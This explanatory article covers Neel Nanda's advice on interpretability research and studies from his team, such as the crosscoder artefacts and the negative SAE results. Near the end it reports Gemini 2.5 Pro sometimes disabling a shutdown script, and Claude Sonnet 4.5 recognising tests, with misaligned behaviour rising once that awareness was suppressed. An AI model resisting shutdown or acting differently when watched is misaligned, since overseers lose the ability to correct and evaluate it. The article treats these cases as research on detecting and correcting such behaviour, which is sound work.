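# Neel Nanda on truth-seeking, prioritisation and speed in safety research

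## The post and the research process it assumes

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. On 27 April 2025 Nanda published *My Research Process*, a post on the three mindsets he considers most important in empirical research: truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical work. It also appeared on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement.

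The post is the second in a sequence Nanda wrote for people in mechanistic interpretability, particularly those new to research. He focuses on deciding what to do next and when to persist with an idea or drop it, and leaves out coding and reading papers. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), published a day earlier, divides research into four stages. The advice on mindsets depends on that division, because a level of care that suits one stage can waste time in another.

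### Nanda and his field

Nanda studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, graduated in 2020, and interned at two trading firms before deciding against finance. According to *About Me*, he then spent a year exploring AI safety through internships, worked at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, and did independent research. He has no doctorate. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he came to run the DeepMind team by accident, when its lead stepped down a few months after he joined as an individual researcher. He mentors mostly through MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He has worked with about 60 scholars there, according to his MATS profile page.

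On the podcast AXRP (2023), he gave two reasons for choosing the field. He enjoyed it, and he thought people would probably build AI systems at least as intelligent as humans and might find it hard to tell whether such a system was trying to do what they wanted or had learned to deceive them.

Looking inside the system might help. A neural network is a long list of numbers combined by simple arithmetic. Training sets the parameters, and the network then computes intermediate results, called activations, for each input. Researchers can easily read all of these numbers, but Nanda told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that nobody knows what they mean.

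Researchers can also change a model's activations to see how its output changes, a technique called activation patching. In Nanda's example from that interview, the researcher records the activations when the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The researcher then asks which sport Babe Ruth plays, but overwrites the activations in one part of the network with the recorded ones. If the answer switches from baseball to basketball, that part of the network carries the relevant knowledge.

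Two further tools recur in Nanda's work. A linear probe is a simple detector for a single concept. To build one for deception, for example, a researcher collects examples of deceptive and honest text, records the model's activations **a** on each, and fits weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**a** + *b* is positive for deceptive examples and negative for honest ones. The researcher has to know in advance what to look for and have labelled examples of it.

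A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no such labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a small number of active components:

**a** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

Here **b** is a constant vector, each **d** is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is active on the input. There may be many thousands of directions, but training favours keeping nearly every *f* at zero. People then read the texts that activate a direction and try to name what those texts have in common. They hope the directions will stand for recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, including some that nobody thought to look for.

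Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Nick Cammarata disputed this in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its best-known evidence and can study most neurons directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how Anthropic's team also turned from decomposing whole networks towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. In April 2025, however, most of the field still assumed superposition and was putting more effort into SAEs than into any other approach.

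### One project through four stages

Nanda's stages are ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Each has what he calls a north star, an overall goal the researcher uses to judge possible actions. One of his examples, the question of whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt in a special token, shows how the goals differ.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a chat model, some special tokens only mark structure, and one marks the end of the user's turn. Each position in the sequence can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. The end-of-turn token comes after the whole prompt, so information from all of it is available there. Since this token has no content of its own, it would be a convenient place to store a summary for use in the reply. Nanda mentions the question only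 as an example of a testable hypothesis, and what follows is one way a project on it could go.

The goal of ideation is to choose a fruitful problem. This can take a long search, or no time at all if a mentor provides the problem. Nanda suggests that people without a mentor replicate and extend an existing paper. At this point our researcher has something much vaguer than a hypothesis about tokens, such as Nanda's example, "what changes in an LLM during chat fine-tuning?" Chat fine-tuning trains a general language model to hold conversations.

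The goal of exploration is to gain information. The researcher runs the same prompts through the versions of the model from before and after chat training, plots activations token by token, changes the wording and looks again. Suppose the activations at the closing marker vary strongly with the topic of the prompt, although the marker is always the same token. That is odd enough to go into the running document of highlights that Nanda recommends keeping. It also suggests a kind of question, namely where the model stores information about the prompt. Nanda thinks that finding the right kind of question is often most of the work in exploration, and that a precise hypothesis tends to follow easily.

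The understanding stage starts once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would bear on it. Here the hypothesis is that the marker holds a summary which the model uses in replying. A linear probe that reads the prompt's topic from the marker would be partial evidence, since information can be present in a network without affecting the output. Patching tests whether the model uses that information. The researcher runs the model on a request for a soup recipe and, at the marker alone, inserts the activations from a question about income tax. If the reply shifts towards tax, the model is using what the marker holds. If the soup recipe is unchanged, the model is probably drawing on the words of the prompt directly. The researcher should also patch the last ordinary word before the marker, because a similar effect there would mean that the marker has no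 special role.

In his outline, Nanda says the goal of this stage is to "convince yourself of a key hypothesis", but in the fuller description he says it is to gain evidence for and against. The second wording is safer to work from, because a researcher who took the first literally could stop at the successful probe.

In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few well-supported claims and communicates them. Our researcher might end up with the single claim that, in the models tested, the closing marker carries the topic of the prompt and the reply depends on it. Nanda sets a higher standard of evidence here than in the understanding stage, because the reader is more sceptical than the researcher and has seen none of the work. He advises his scholars to begin writing a month before a conference deadline, partly because writing exposes gaps in the work. A draft might reveal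 that every prompt in the experiments was a single sentence long. The researcher then returns to understanding, or even to exploration, which Nanda regards as normal.

### Why beginners get stuck

The distinction between exploration and understanding matters most in Nanda's explanation of why junior researchers often get stuck early in a project and cannot say what to do next. He thinks they are mistaken about which stage they are in. They believe they should be testing hypotheses, so they expect a clear goal and an obvious next step, and they feel bad when they have neither. But they are still exploring, and it is normal to have neither at that stage.

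In the example above, this is the person who has been told to study chat training and is trying to think of the decisive experiment. No such experiment exists yet, because they have no hypothesis to test. Nanda recommends having a set of routine ways to learn more about a problem, such as plotting the data differently or trying new prompts, and tolerating some uncertainty about where they will lead. He also thinks a researcher who is exploring should keep asking how much they are learning for the time spent, and change approach if they aren't learning much.

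Nanda's diagnosis is based on his experience as a supervisor, and he gives no figures for how often it fits. Beginners can also stall because they lack the technical skill to run the next experiment, or because the problem was a poor choice, and then more exploration would not help much. Someone who is stuck can check the diagnosis easily by trying to write down a hypothesis and the evidence that would count against it. If they cannot, Nanda's explanation is a good first guess.

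### Three mindsets, and the judgement behind them

The three mindsets apply at every stage, with different emphasis. Truth-seeking means actively doubting one's own results, on the grounds that many research findings are false by default. Prioritisation means choosing deliberately among many possible actions, because time is short and the choice largely determines whether a project succeeds. Moving fast means removing delays between having an idea and learning from it, and being willing to act without knowing the correct next step.

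Nanda warns that it is very hard to come close to perfection in even one item on the list, and says he is himself "nowhere near the ideal on any of these". He asks readers to treat the items as aims and not to berate themselves for falling short.

All three call for judgement, which Nanda calls research taste and makes the subject of the next post in the sequence. He defines taste as the learned judgement that guides any open-ended research decision, a broader meaning than the knack for picking good problems that researchers often use the phrase for. During exploration, taste helps a researcher tell interesting anomalies from boring ones. Later it helps them design experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and choose which findings to put at the centre of a paper. Gut feeling is the most obvious source of taste, but Nanda also includes technical knowledge of the domain, a sense of which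 problems matter to the field, and enough conviction to get through setbacks.

He thinks talent plays a part, but that people mostly learn taste, and slowly. He compares this to training a neural network that starts out bad and improves with data. Data are scarce because feedback is slow. A researcher may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but can wait months to find out whether a research idea was any good. One reader of the mindsets post described a similar experience, becoming passable first at distillation, then at understanding, then at exploration, and finally at ideation.

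Nanda sees two ways to speed this up. The first is to get more data, above all from a mentor. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the student predicts the mentor's answer and reasons, then looks into any mismatch. Readers can do the same with published papers by guessing the methods and results before reading on, although papers are a skewed sample because failures are seldom published. The second is to learn more from each case by writing down predictions and reviewing them once the results are in. He warns that, in his experience, people usually become confident well before they develop good judgement. Many of the people he mentors start out too attached to flawed ideas, and seeing a few of those ideas fail tends to help them.

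Good prioritisation requires taste that beginners do not yet have. Nanda advises them to rely on a mentor's judgement at first, especially when choosing a problem, and to practise the skills that give quick feedback.

Nanda's post on taste ends by promising that the fourth post would come out soon and say more about ideation, the stage of choosing problems, which he considers the slowest to learn. The fourth post was instead *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), dated 12 May. In early 2026 the sequence page of *How I Think About My Research Process* listed four posts, none of them on ideation, and the promised post does not seem to have appeared elsewhere. Nanda has since offered some brief advice on the subject, which is to spend at least an hour writing down 20 or more ideas, score each out of ten, and only then compare scores with a mentor.

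### The basis and limits Nanda gives

Nanda bases his account of the research process on his experience as a supervisor; he had supervised more than 20 papers by April 2025. He describes the four stages as a mental model that has worked for him and for others, not as the definitive way to do research. He warns that his own experience heavily influences the account and that it may not apply to the reader, and he invites other researchers to disagree. He also thanks Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a co-author of the first post. He gave the model a long voice memo and about 200,000 tokens of his earlier posts.

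Nanda wrote the post for mechanistic interpretability and hopes that the advice will serve any empirical science with short feedback loops, "and possibly even beyond that". He uses "feedback loop" to mean the path from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result. That path is often very short in interpretability, because the model already exists and the researcher only has to run it again with something changed. The exploration he describes relies on this. A person who can make a new plot every few minutes loses little by trying ten things to see which is surprising. If each experiment means training a large model from scratch or following patients for a year, ten speculative attempts could use up the whole budget, so researchers have to do much more of their thinking before the first run.

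## Truth-seeking, and a finding that was partly an artefact

Nanda advises researchers to doubt their own results, but he has found that telling people to try harder at this does little. "Insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside", he writes; it feels like doing research. Someone who has overlooked a rival explanation sees only a hypothesis, an experiment and a result that fits. Nanda therefore wants researchers to make specific checks a routine part of their work, so that they do the checks even when they feel no doubt.

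One such check is to compare a result with a baseline. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said researchers often make the mistake of computing a number and deciding it is big without finding out what they would have got by shuffling the data or guessing at random. Suppose a probe for deception classifies 80% of a set of texts correctly. If 78% of those texts are honest, a detector that labelled every text honest would do almost as well.

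### What to check at each stage

During exploration, the main danger is having too few ideas. Researchers get attached to one or two hypotheses and miss what is going on. Nanda thinks the textbook picture of hypothesis testing encourages this, because it assumes researchers can list all the hypotheses in advance. He would put most of the probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". Before moving on to the understanding stage, researchers should look for anomalies their favoured hypothesis doesn't explain, and ask a mentor or a language model for alternatives. Nanda doesn't mind if an explorer believes something false for a while, or spends a day on a single prompt, because someone who keeps gathering varied information and trying to break their own beliefs will soon notice the mistake.

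He is stricter about the understanding stage, where he wants quantitative evidence. A researcher who must rely on individual examples should pick them at random, since it is easy to cherry-pick without meaning to. If an SAE component responds to a thousand texts, a researcher who reads only the five that best fit its supposed meaning learns little about the other 995. Nanda makes an exception for claims that something exists, which need only one example, however the researcher found it.

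During distillation, researchers are tempted to choose the story that looks best. Nanda asks them to publish negative results, avoid overstating positive ones and discuss the main limitations. He thinks far less of a paper when he notices a serious limitation it leaves out, but thinks well of one that raises the limitation and partly answers it. In a September 2025 guide, he added that if a language model wrote most of the code for a key experiment, the researcher should reimplement it by hand before publishing.

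### Comparing hypotheses with numbers

Nanda also recommends that researchers borrow a habit from Bayesian statistics and ask whether an observation was more likely under hypothesis A or hypothesis B, not just whether their preferred hypothesis predicted it. He considers explicit numbers overkill in most cases, but a worked example shows how much the question matters.

In the earlier project on the end-of-turn marker, the researcher gives a 60% chance to the hypothesis that the marker holds a summary of the prompt. Another 20% goes to the boring alternative that every late position in the text carries some information about the topic and the marker has no special role. The remaining 20% goes to explanations that nobody has thought of. The researcher could run either the linear probe for the topic or the patching experiment, which succeeds if patching at the marker changes the reply but patching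 at the last ordinary word does not. For each experiment, the table lists invented chances of success under each hypothesis and shows how a success would change the 60/20/20 split.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance that the probe succeeds | After probe success | Chance that patching succeeds | After patching success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The marker holds a summary that the model uses | 60% | 90% | 67.5% | 90% | 87.1% |
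| Any late position would carry the topic | 20% | 80% | 20% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Something else | 20% | 50% | 12.5% | 30% | 9.7% |

The first result comes from multiplying each starting probability by the chance of success, which gives 0.54, 0.16 and 0.10. These add up to 0.80, and 0.54 divided by 0.80 is 67.5%. The favourite explanation gave both successes a 90% probability, but the patching result is much stronger evidence because the boring explanation made it unlikely. On these numbers, patching also had a 38% chance of failing, and a failure would have cut the favourite's probability to about 16%.

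The bottom row is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can work out what an unstated hypothesis predicts. The result also depends on the starting split. An explorer who follows Nanda's advice might give 60% to the unknown, 25% to the favourite and 15% to the boring explanation. The same patching success would then raise the favourite to only 54%.

### Components that seemed unique to the chat model

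Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, dealt with a boring explanation of this sort in real research. Nanda is the last author of the paper, which appeared in the same month as his post. The team wanted to know what chat training adds to a general language model, known as the base model. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. A crosscoder rewrites the activations of two models at once, using one shared list of components:

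base activations ≈ **b** + *f*₁**p**₁ + *f*₂**p**₂ + …

chat activations ≈ **c** + *f*₁**q**₁ + *f*₂**q**₂ + …

On any given text, a component has a single strength *f* for both models but a separate direction in each, **p** in the base model and **q** in the chat model. If a component doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, training should shrink **p** to almost nothing. A component with a long **q** and a very short **p** therefore looks like a concept that chat training created.

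The team trained a crosscoder with 73,728 components on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In 3,176 components, **p** was at most a fifth as long as **q**. On the standard reading, each of these components represented a concept unique to the chat model.

Their doubts began when they looked at the components themselves. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the team's own account of the work, most of the 3,176 had no recognisable meaning and seemed like noise. The formula used in training suggested a reason. To keep most strengths at zero, the original crosscoder adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, called an L1 penalty. For each component it is proportional to

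*f* × (length of **p** + length of **q**)

This can produce false "chat-only" components in two ways. One, which the paper calls complete shrinkage, can occur when a concept is strong in the chat model and weak but present in the base model. A nonzero **p** would slightly reduce the error on the base model but increase the penalty. If the penalty would rise by more than the error would fall, training pushes **p** to zero and the concept appears to be missing from the base model.

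The other way is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept in two. Suppose a concept is active at strength 3 and has a direction of length 1 in both models. A single shared component has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead use one component for the base model and another for the chat model, with penalties of 3 × (1 + 0) and 3 × (0 + 1), which also total 6. The reconstruction is identical, so training does not favour the single shared component, which is the accurate description. The team found 109 pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only components that pointed in nearly the same direction.

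To measure the problem, they developed a test called latent scaling. For each suspect component, they calculated how much of its chat direction best fitted the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model and divided the first amount by the second. As a simplified example, suppose a component is active on 100 tokens, and its concept is present on all 100 in the chat model and on 80 in the base model, at equal strength. The ratio is then 0.8. A concept that exists only in the chat model would have a ratio close to 0.

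The team calculated this ratio for the activity that the other components left unexplained, to detect shrinkage, and for the crosscoder's reconstruction, to detect decoupling. They also calculated it for components that the two models clearly share, to see what a high score looked like. When they repeated the analysis on a crosscoder that Connor Kissane and colleagues had trained separately, they found a similar overlap between "chat-only" and shared components.

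Counting a ratio above 0.6 as a false identification, 2,132 of the 3,176 components were false, or 67%.

### The repair

The team replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest components, an average of 100 per token in this experiment, and sets the rest to zero. Because BatchTopK does not penalise length, it does not create the same pressure to shrink **p**. It also discourages splitting a shared concept in two, since that would use two of the limited places instead of one. The new crosscoder labelled 134 components as unique to the chat model, and only one failed the test.

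The team repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In two of these, the later model had further training on medical text or on reasoning problems.

| Model and type of training | Labelled unique with L1 | Share false | Labelled unique with BatchTopK | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
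| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The original method did badly on every pair. The last two rows are weaker evidence for the fix, because a crosscoder that labels nothing as unique cannot make a false identification.

The 67% figure also depends on the cut-off. If a component needs a ratio below 0.2 to count as unique to the chat model, only 13 from the original Gemma crosscoder qualify, compared with 301 from the repaired one. With a lenient cut-off of 0.8, the numbers are 2,970 and 3,269. The repaired crosscoder does better at every cut-off, but how much of the original finding was an artefact depends on how different a concept must be in the two models before it counts as new.

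A further experiment tested whether the labels were related to the model's behaviour. The team took the base model's activations, replaced chosen components with their chat versions and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how close the output came to the real chat model's output. With BatchTopK, the half of the components that looked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap on the opening tokens of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the half that looked most specific did no better than the rest.

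Yet when the team replaced every component, both crosscoders closed about 78% of that gap. They captured roughly the same information, so an overall performance score would not have revealed the mistake, which was in the labels. Some of the original finding survived, since the repaired crosscoder contained components unique to the chat model that had clear meanings, such as false information, personal questions to the model and several kinds of request the model refuses.

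The team then questioned the repaired tool too. BatchTopK favours shared components, because a component that helps to reconstruct both models makes better use of the limited number of places. In *What We Learned*, the team compared the crosscoder with a simpler alternative, an ordinary SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations. Over whole replies, the crosscoder recovered 60% of the behavioural gap and the SAE recovered 88%. The team concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default tool for this work.

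They also acknowledged that methods are hard to compare when nobody knows the right answer, and proposed testing them on models that researchers had changed in known ways. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on narrow subjects and found that simple tools could reveal what the training had been about. Nanda has since argued more generally for outside checks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recommends giving a project an objective task, partly because success or failure on it helps to show whether an insight is true.

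### Are half of all papers useless?

Nanda estimates that "at least 50% of papers are basically useless due to insufficient skepticism". He says one of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation that the researchers did not test.

This is a personal estimate, and no replication study or audit of machine-learning papers from 2025 or 2026 appears to test it. Nanda doesn't say which papers he has in mind or how he counted them, and the papers a specialist happens to read are not a random sample. His claim is also stronger than saying that the papers leave out a test, since a paper can omit a test that its result would have passed. A paper with a false headline can still contribute a useful method or dataset. For example, most of the apparent chat-only components that the crosscoder found in Gemma were false by the team's main count, but the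 method was worth repairing.

A fair audit would require someone to draw papers at random, ask specialists for the most plausible boring explanation of each main result, and run the missing experiments. This would be practical in interpretability, where experiments often need few resources and many of the models are public. Without such an audit, the 50% figure is best treated as one experienced reader's report of how often he is unconvinced. Beginners can still act on it by looking for boring explanations of their own results before a reader like Nanda does.

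### Who rewards candour

Nanda argues that honesty about weak results also helps a researcher's career. He finds it easy to tell when a paper exaggerates, and thinks researchers should care most about impressing the experienced people in their field, who are the hardest to fool. He adds that mechanistic interpretability has a healthy culture, and that he has had only positive feedback for publishing negative results.

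Whether this works depends on who is judging. A prospective mentor who knows the field may well notice an untested explanation and mark the paper down. A conference reviewer with several papers to read, or an employer from another field, may notice only that the claims sound modest. Nanda warns that people who write for conferences can end up choosing evidence that reviewers will like over evidence that would settle the question. His experience also may not carry over to beginners. He was already leading a team at Google DeepMind when it published its negative results on SAEs, and an unknown student may find it harder to get anyone to read about a failed project.

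The crosscoder paper is one encouraging case. Its title, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, put the problem first, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for its main track in 2025. But the paper also offered a fix and new findings, so its acceptance is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a purely negative result.

### Too much scepticism

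Nanda also warns that researchers can be too sceptical to explore what would follow from a promising but unproven idea. He considers this exploration essential to designing good experiments. When he designs one himself, he often imagines that the hypothesis is true and works out what else he would expect to see, which gives him predictions to test.

In the Inside View interview, Nanda summed up his approach as "strong beliefs weakly held". He advised having at least two hypotheses and expecting them to be wrong, because someone with no expectations has trouble noticing a surprise.

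Nanda gave an example from research on a language model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but only with complex probes; linear probes for black and white pieces failed. This counted against the widely held idea that networks represent concepts as directions, and a strict sceptic might have dropped the idea. Nanda thought the result was odd and looked further. He found that the model did use directions, but for "the current player's colour" and "the other player's colour". Since the players alternate, the same direction stands for black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe for black could not work across the whole game.

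Confidence in an unproven idea helped in that case, but it could equally have kept him searching for something that wasn't there. Nanda's safeguard is to keep trying to falsify the idea while exploring it, and to do so quickly. He doesn't say how many failures would justify abandoning it.

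## Prioritisation, and the decision to move away from sparse autoencoders

Nanda counts prioritisation, which includes knowing when to abandon an idea, among the main things he adds as a mentor. Doing it well takes research taste, but he thinks most people could improve a good deal just by stopping to ask whether they could be doing something better. He says people rarely ask this because nothing prompts them to.

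### Goals, plans and reviews

Each stage of research has its north star, and within a project Nanda writes down goals at three scales: an overall goal for months, a sub-goal for weeks and an objective for days. In the project on the end-of-turn marker, the goal might be to find out where a chat model stores information about the prompt. The sub-goal could be to test whether the marker matters, and this week's objective to get the patching experiment working on 50 pairs of prompts. If the researcher is rewriting the plotting code by Thursday, glancing at the written objective should prompt them to ask why.

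He also recommends writing a rough plan, at least for the current stage, with an estimate of how long each step will take. He expects people to depart from it a lot, but writing it helps them notice uncertainties they could ask someone about and steps they could skip. He wouldn't usually spend more than a few hours on a plan unless a mentor will comment on it in detail. Even then, the student may overrule the mentor, who has better general instincts but knows much less about the specific problem.

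Nanda suggests checking priorities at least once a day and doing a longer review each week. In the weekly review, researchers ask what their goal is, what progress they have made, what took the most time and what blocked them. They also ask what mistakes they made and how to prevent them, what still confuses them and whether they are missing something. Between reviews, Nanda wants people to carry out the plan without worrying about whether it is the best one. He regards planning and executing as different mental modes and thinks people should not attempt both at once.

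### When to drop a direction

Nanda wants researchers to be ruthless about dropping less promising directions, but he warns that someone who keeps switching will learn nothing. Suppose every new direction takes three days of reading and setting up. A researcher who switches every week has two days out of five for experiments. One who switches every four weeks has 17 out of 20, but may spend most of them on a direction that looked hopeless by the end of the first week.

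Some people spend too long on one line of work, while others never start because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity. Advice to give up sooner helps the first group and harms the second, so Nanda tells readers to take the advice that corrects their own failing and ignore the rest. He thinks they probably know which failing they have, though this is less clear for beginners, since someone who has abandoned three projects may be impatient or may have had three bad projects. Notes from weekly reviews would help, because they show how long each direction lasted and why it ended.

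### The order of the steps

Nanda's post recommends *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) that gives a more exact rule for choosing what to do first. Steinhardt argues for starting with the tasks that are most informative per unit time, rather than the easiest or quickest ones.

Suppose a project works only if two steps both succeed. Step A takes 10 hours and succeeds 90% of the time. Step B takes 2 hours and succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step fails, the researcher stops and never does the second. The expected times are:

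A first: 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 hours

B first: 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 hours

The project has a 45% chance of success whichever step comes first. The order only changes how much time the researcher spends before discovering that the project won't work. With two steps, it is better to start with the one that has the higher chance of failure per hour. That is B, at 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25, compared with 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01 for A.

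Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* condenses the rule to doing the risky thing first, but adds that the time each step takes also matters. If one step takes 20 hours and fails half the time, and another takes one hour and fails 5% of the time, starting with the safer one is slightly better because the expected time is 20 hours rather than 20.5.

The calculation assumes that the researcher knows the probabilities, that the steps can be done in either order and that their results are independent. It also assumes that failure is final and easy to recognise, but an experiment may fail only because of a bug in the code. It ignores by-products, such as a dataset that would be useful in another project. It also requires a list of steps, which a researcher who is still exploring doesn't have. Nanda applies the idea more loosely at that stage. Researchers who are exploring can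 seldom predict which experiment will teach them the most, but they can usually guess how long each will take, so they tend to run the quick ones first.

Steinhardt's evidence for the approach is his own experience. In the essay's opening, quoted in a link post on the EA Forum, he says he made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project every four months on average. He acknowledges that other changes contributed. One commenter on the link post suggested that even smart people avoid the part of a project that could show they are on the wrong track. If so, the rule could help people who guess the probabilities badly, because they would still face that part early.

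### Testing sparse autoencoders on a real task

After spending much of 2024 on SAEs, Nanda's team had to decide whether to stop working on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and other team members, including Nanda, published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team could not check an SAE's components against the right answer, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems later, they should already do some useful task better than simpler methods.

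The team chose to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. Some of these prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's refusals, and the detector had to work on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. The team thought SAEs might have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe uses all of a model's activations at some point in the network, so it can learn accidental features of the training examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE components seemed more likely to detect harmful intent itself.

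They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 unfamiliar ones for the hardest test. To make the task harder, they also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words. They took activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

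The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE component could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 components could, and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. The original SAEs had not been trained on real conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data to make the comparison fair. This closed only about half the gap.

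A further experiment suggested one reason. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the probe's score by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost information that mattered for the unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs did help the team check the data. One component responded to question marks, and it separated the two groups well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such giveaways before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

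Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening, but not enough on their own to change direction. The task might have suited SAEs badly, and the team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on it. Other groups' results mattered too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but that adding them to standard methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* was not a fully independent check, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-authored it, but SAEs had also done badly in separate projects on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour.

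The team stopped prioritising basic SAE research and turned to other topics, including comparisons between models, the subject of the crosscoder paper. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and puzzling behaviour, and said it might return to basic research on them for an especially promising idea or after real progress on their known flaws. Other researchers continued to develop SAEs, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June included a new SAE variant.

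### Proxy tasks and time limits

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues concluded that the team would have made faster progress if it had used practical tests from the start. For much of 2024 it had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active components. The scores improved, but nobody could say how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful. In Steinhardt's terms, the team had put off an informative step that was quite likely to fail. The delay was partly excusable, because the team could easily have blamed an early failure on the crudeness of the first SAEs.

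The team now recommends pairing each north star with a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the larger goal. Researchers should ask whether success on the task would convince them that they had made progress. For example, one north star is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and a proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in its tests but was good at recognising when it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

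The team also advises trying the simplest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, so the researchers read its written reasoning. This suggested that the model's instructions were ambiguous about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

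The team sets a time limit on exploratory work. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if there are no promising signs. Someone who hasn't found a proxy task by then can extend the limit only once, for a fixed period. The team calls two weeks ambitious and says the right length depends on how slow and expensive the experiments are.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that recognises only explicit statements of an intention to lie could get a perfect score and still miss real deception. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. One group he supervised spent a month or two exploring what a chat model's "assistant" character is, with no clear goal, before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. A strict two-week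 limit might have ended that project. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's team has great research taste and early access to new models, where there is plenty to find.

### The case for full understanding

One commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that demanding a payoff within ten years discourages such work. The team concedes this might be true, and its members disagree about how much weight to give it. But they think interpretability researchers already lean towards curiosity-driven work and tend to persist too long, so the next person to join should lean the other way. This argument applies Nanda's advice about correcting your own failing to a whole field. It depends on knowing which way the field leans, and the team admits it is hard to tell whether too many people are working on full reverse-engineering.

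Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended that goal four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, giving his own opinion and not OpenAI's. He argued that understanding a network's mechanisms can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it will stop working.

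Gao agrees that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious work can provide its own. Researchers can identify a circuit, the small part of a network that they think produces some behaviour, then disable everything else and see whether the behaviour persists. In 2022 a well-known circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did this by training new models that were easier to interpret, and has not yet shown that the approach works on existing ones. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests Gao knows of.

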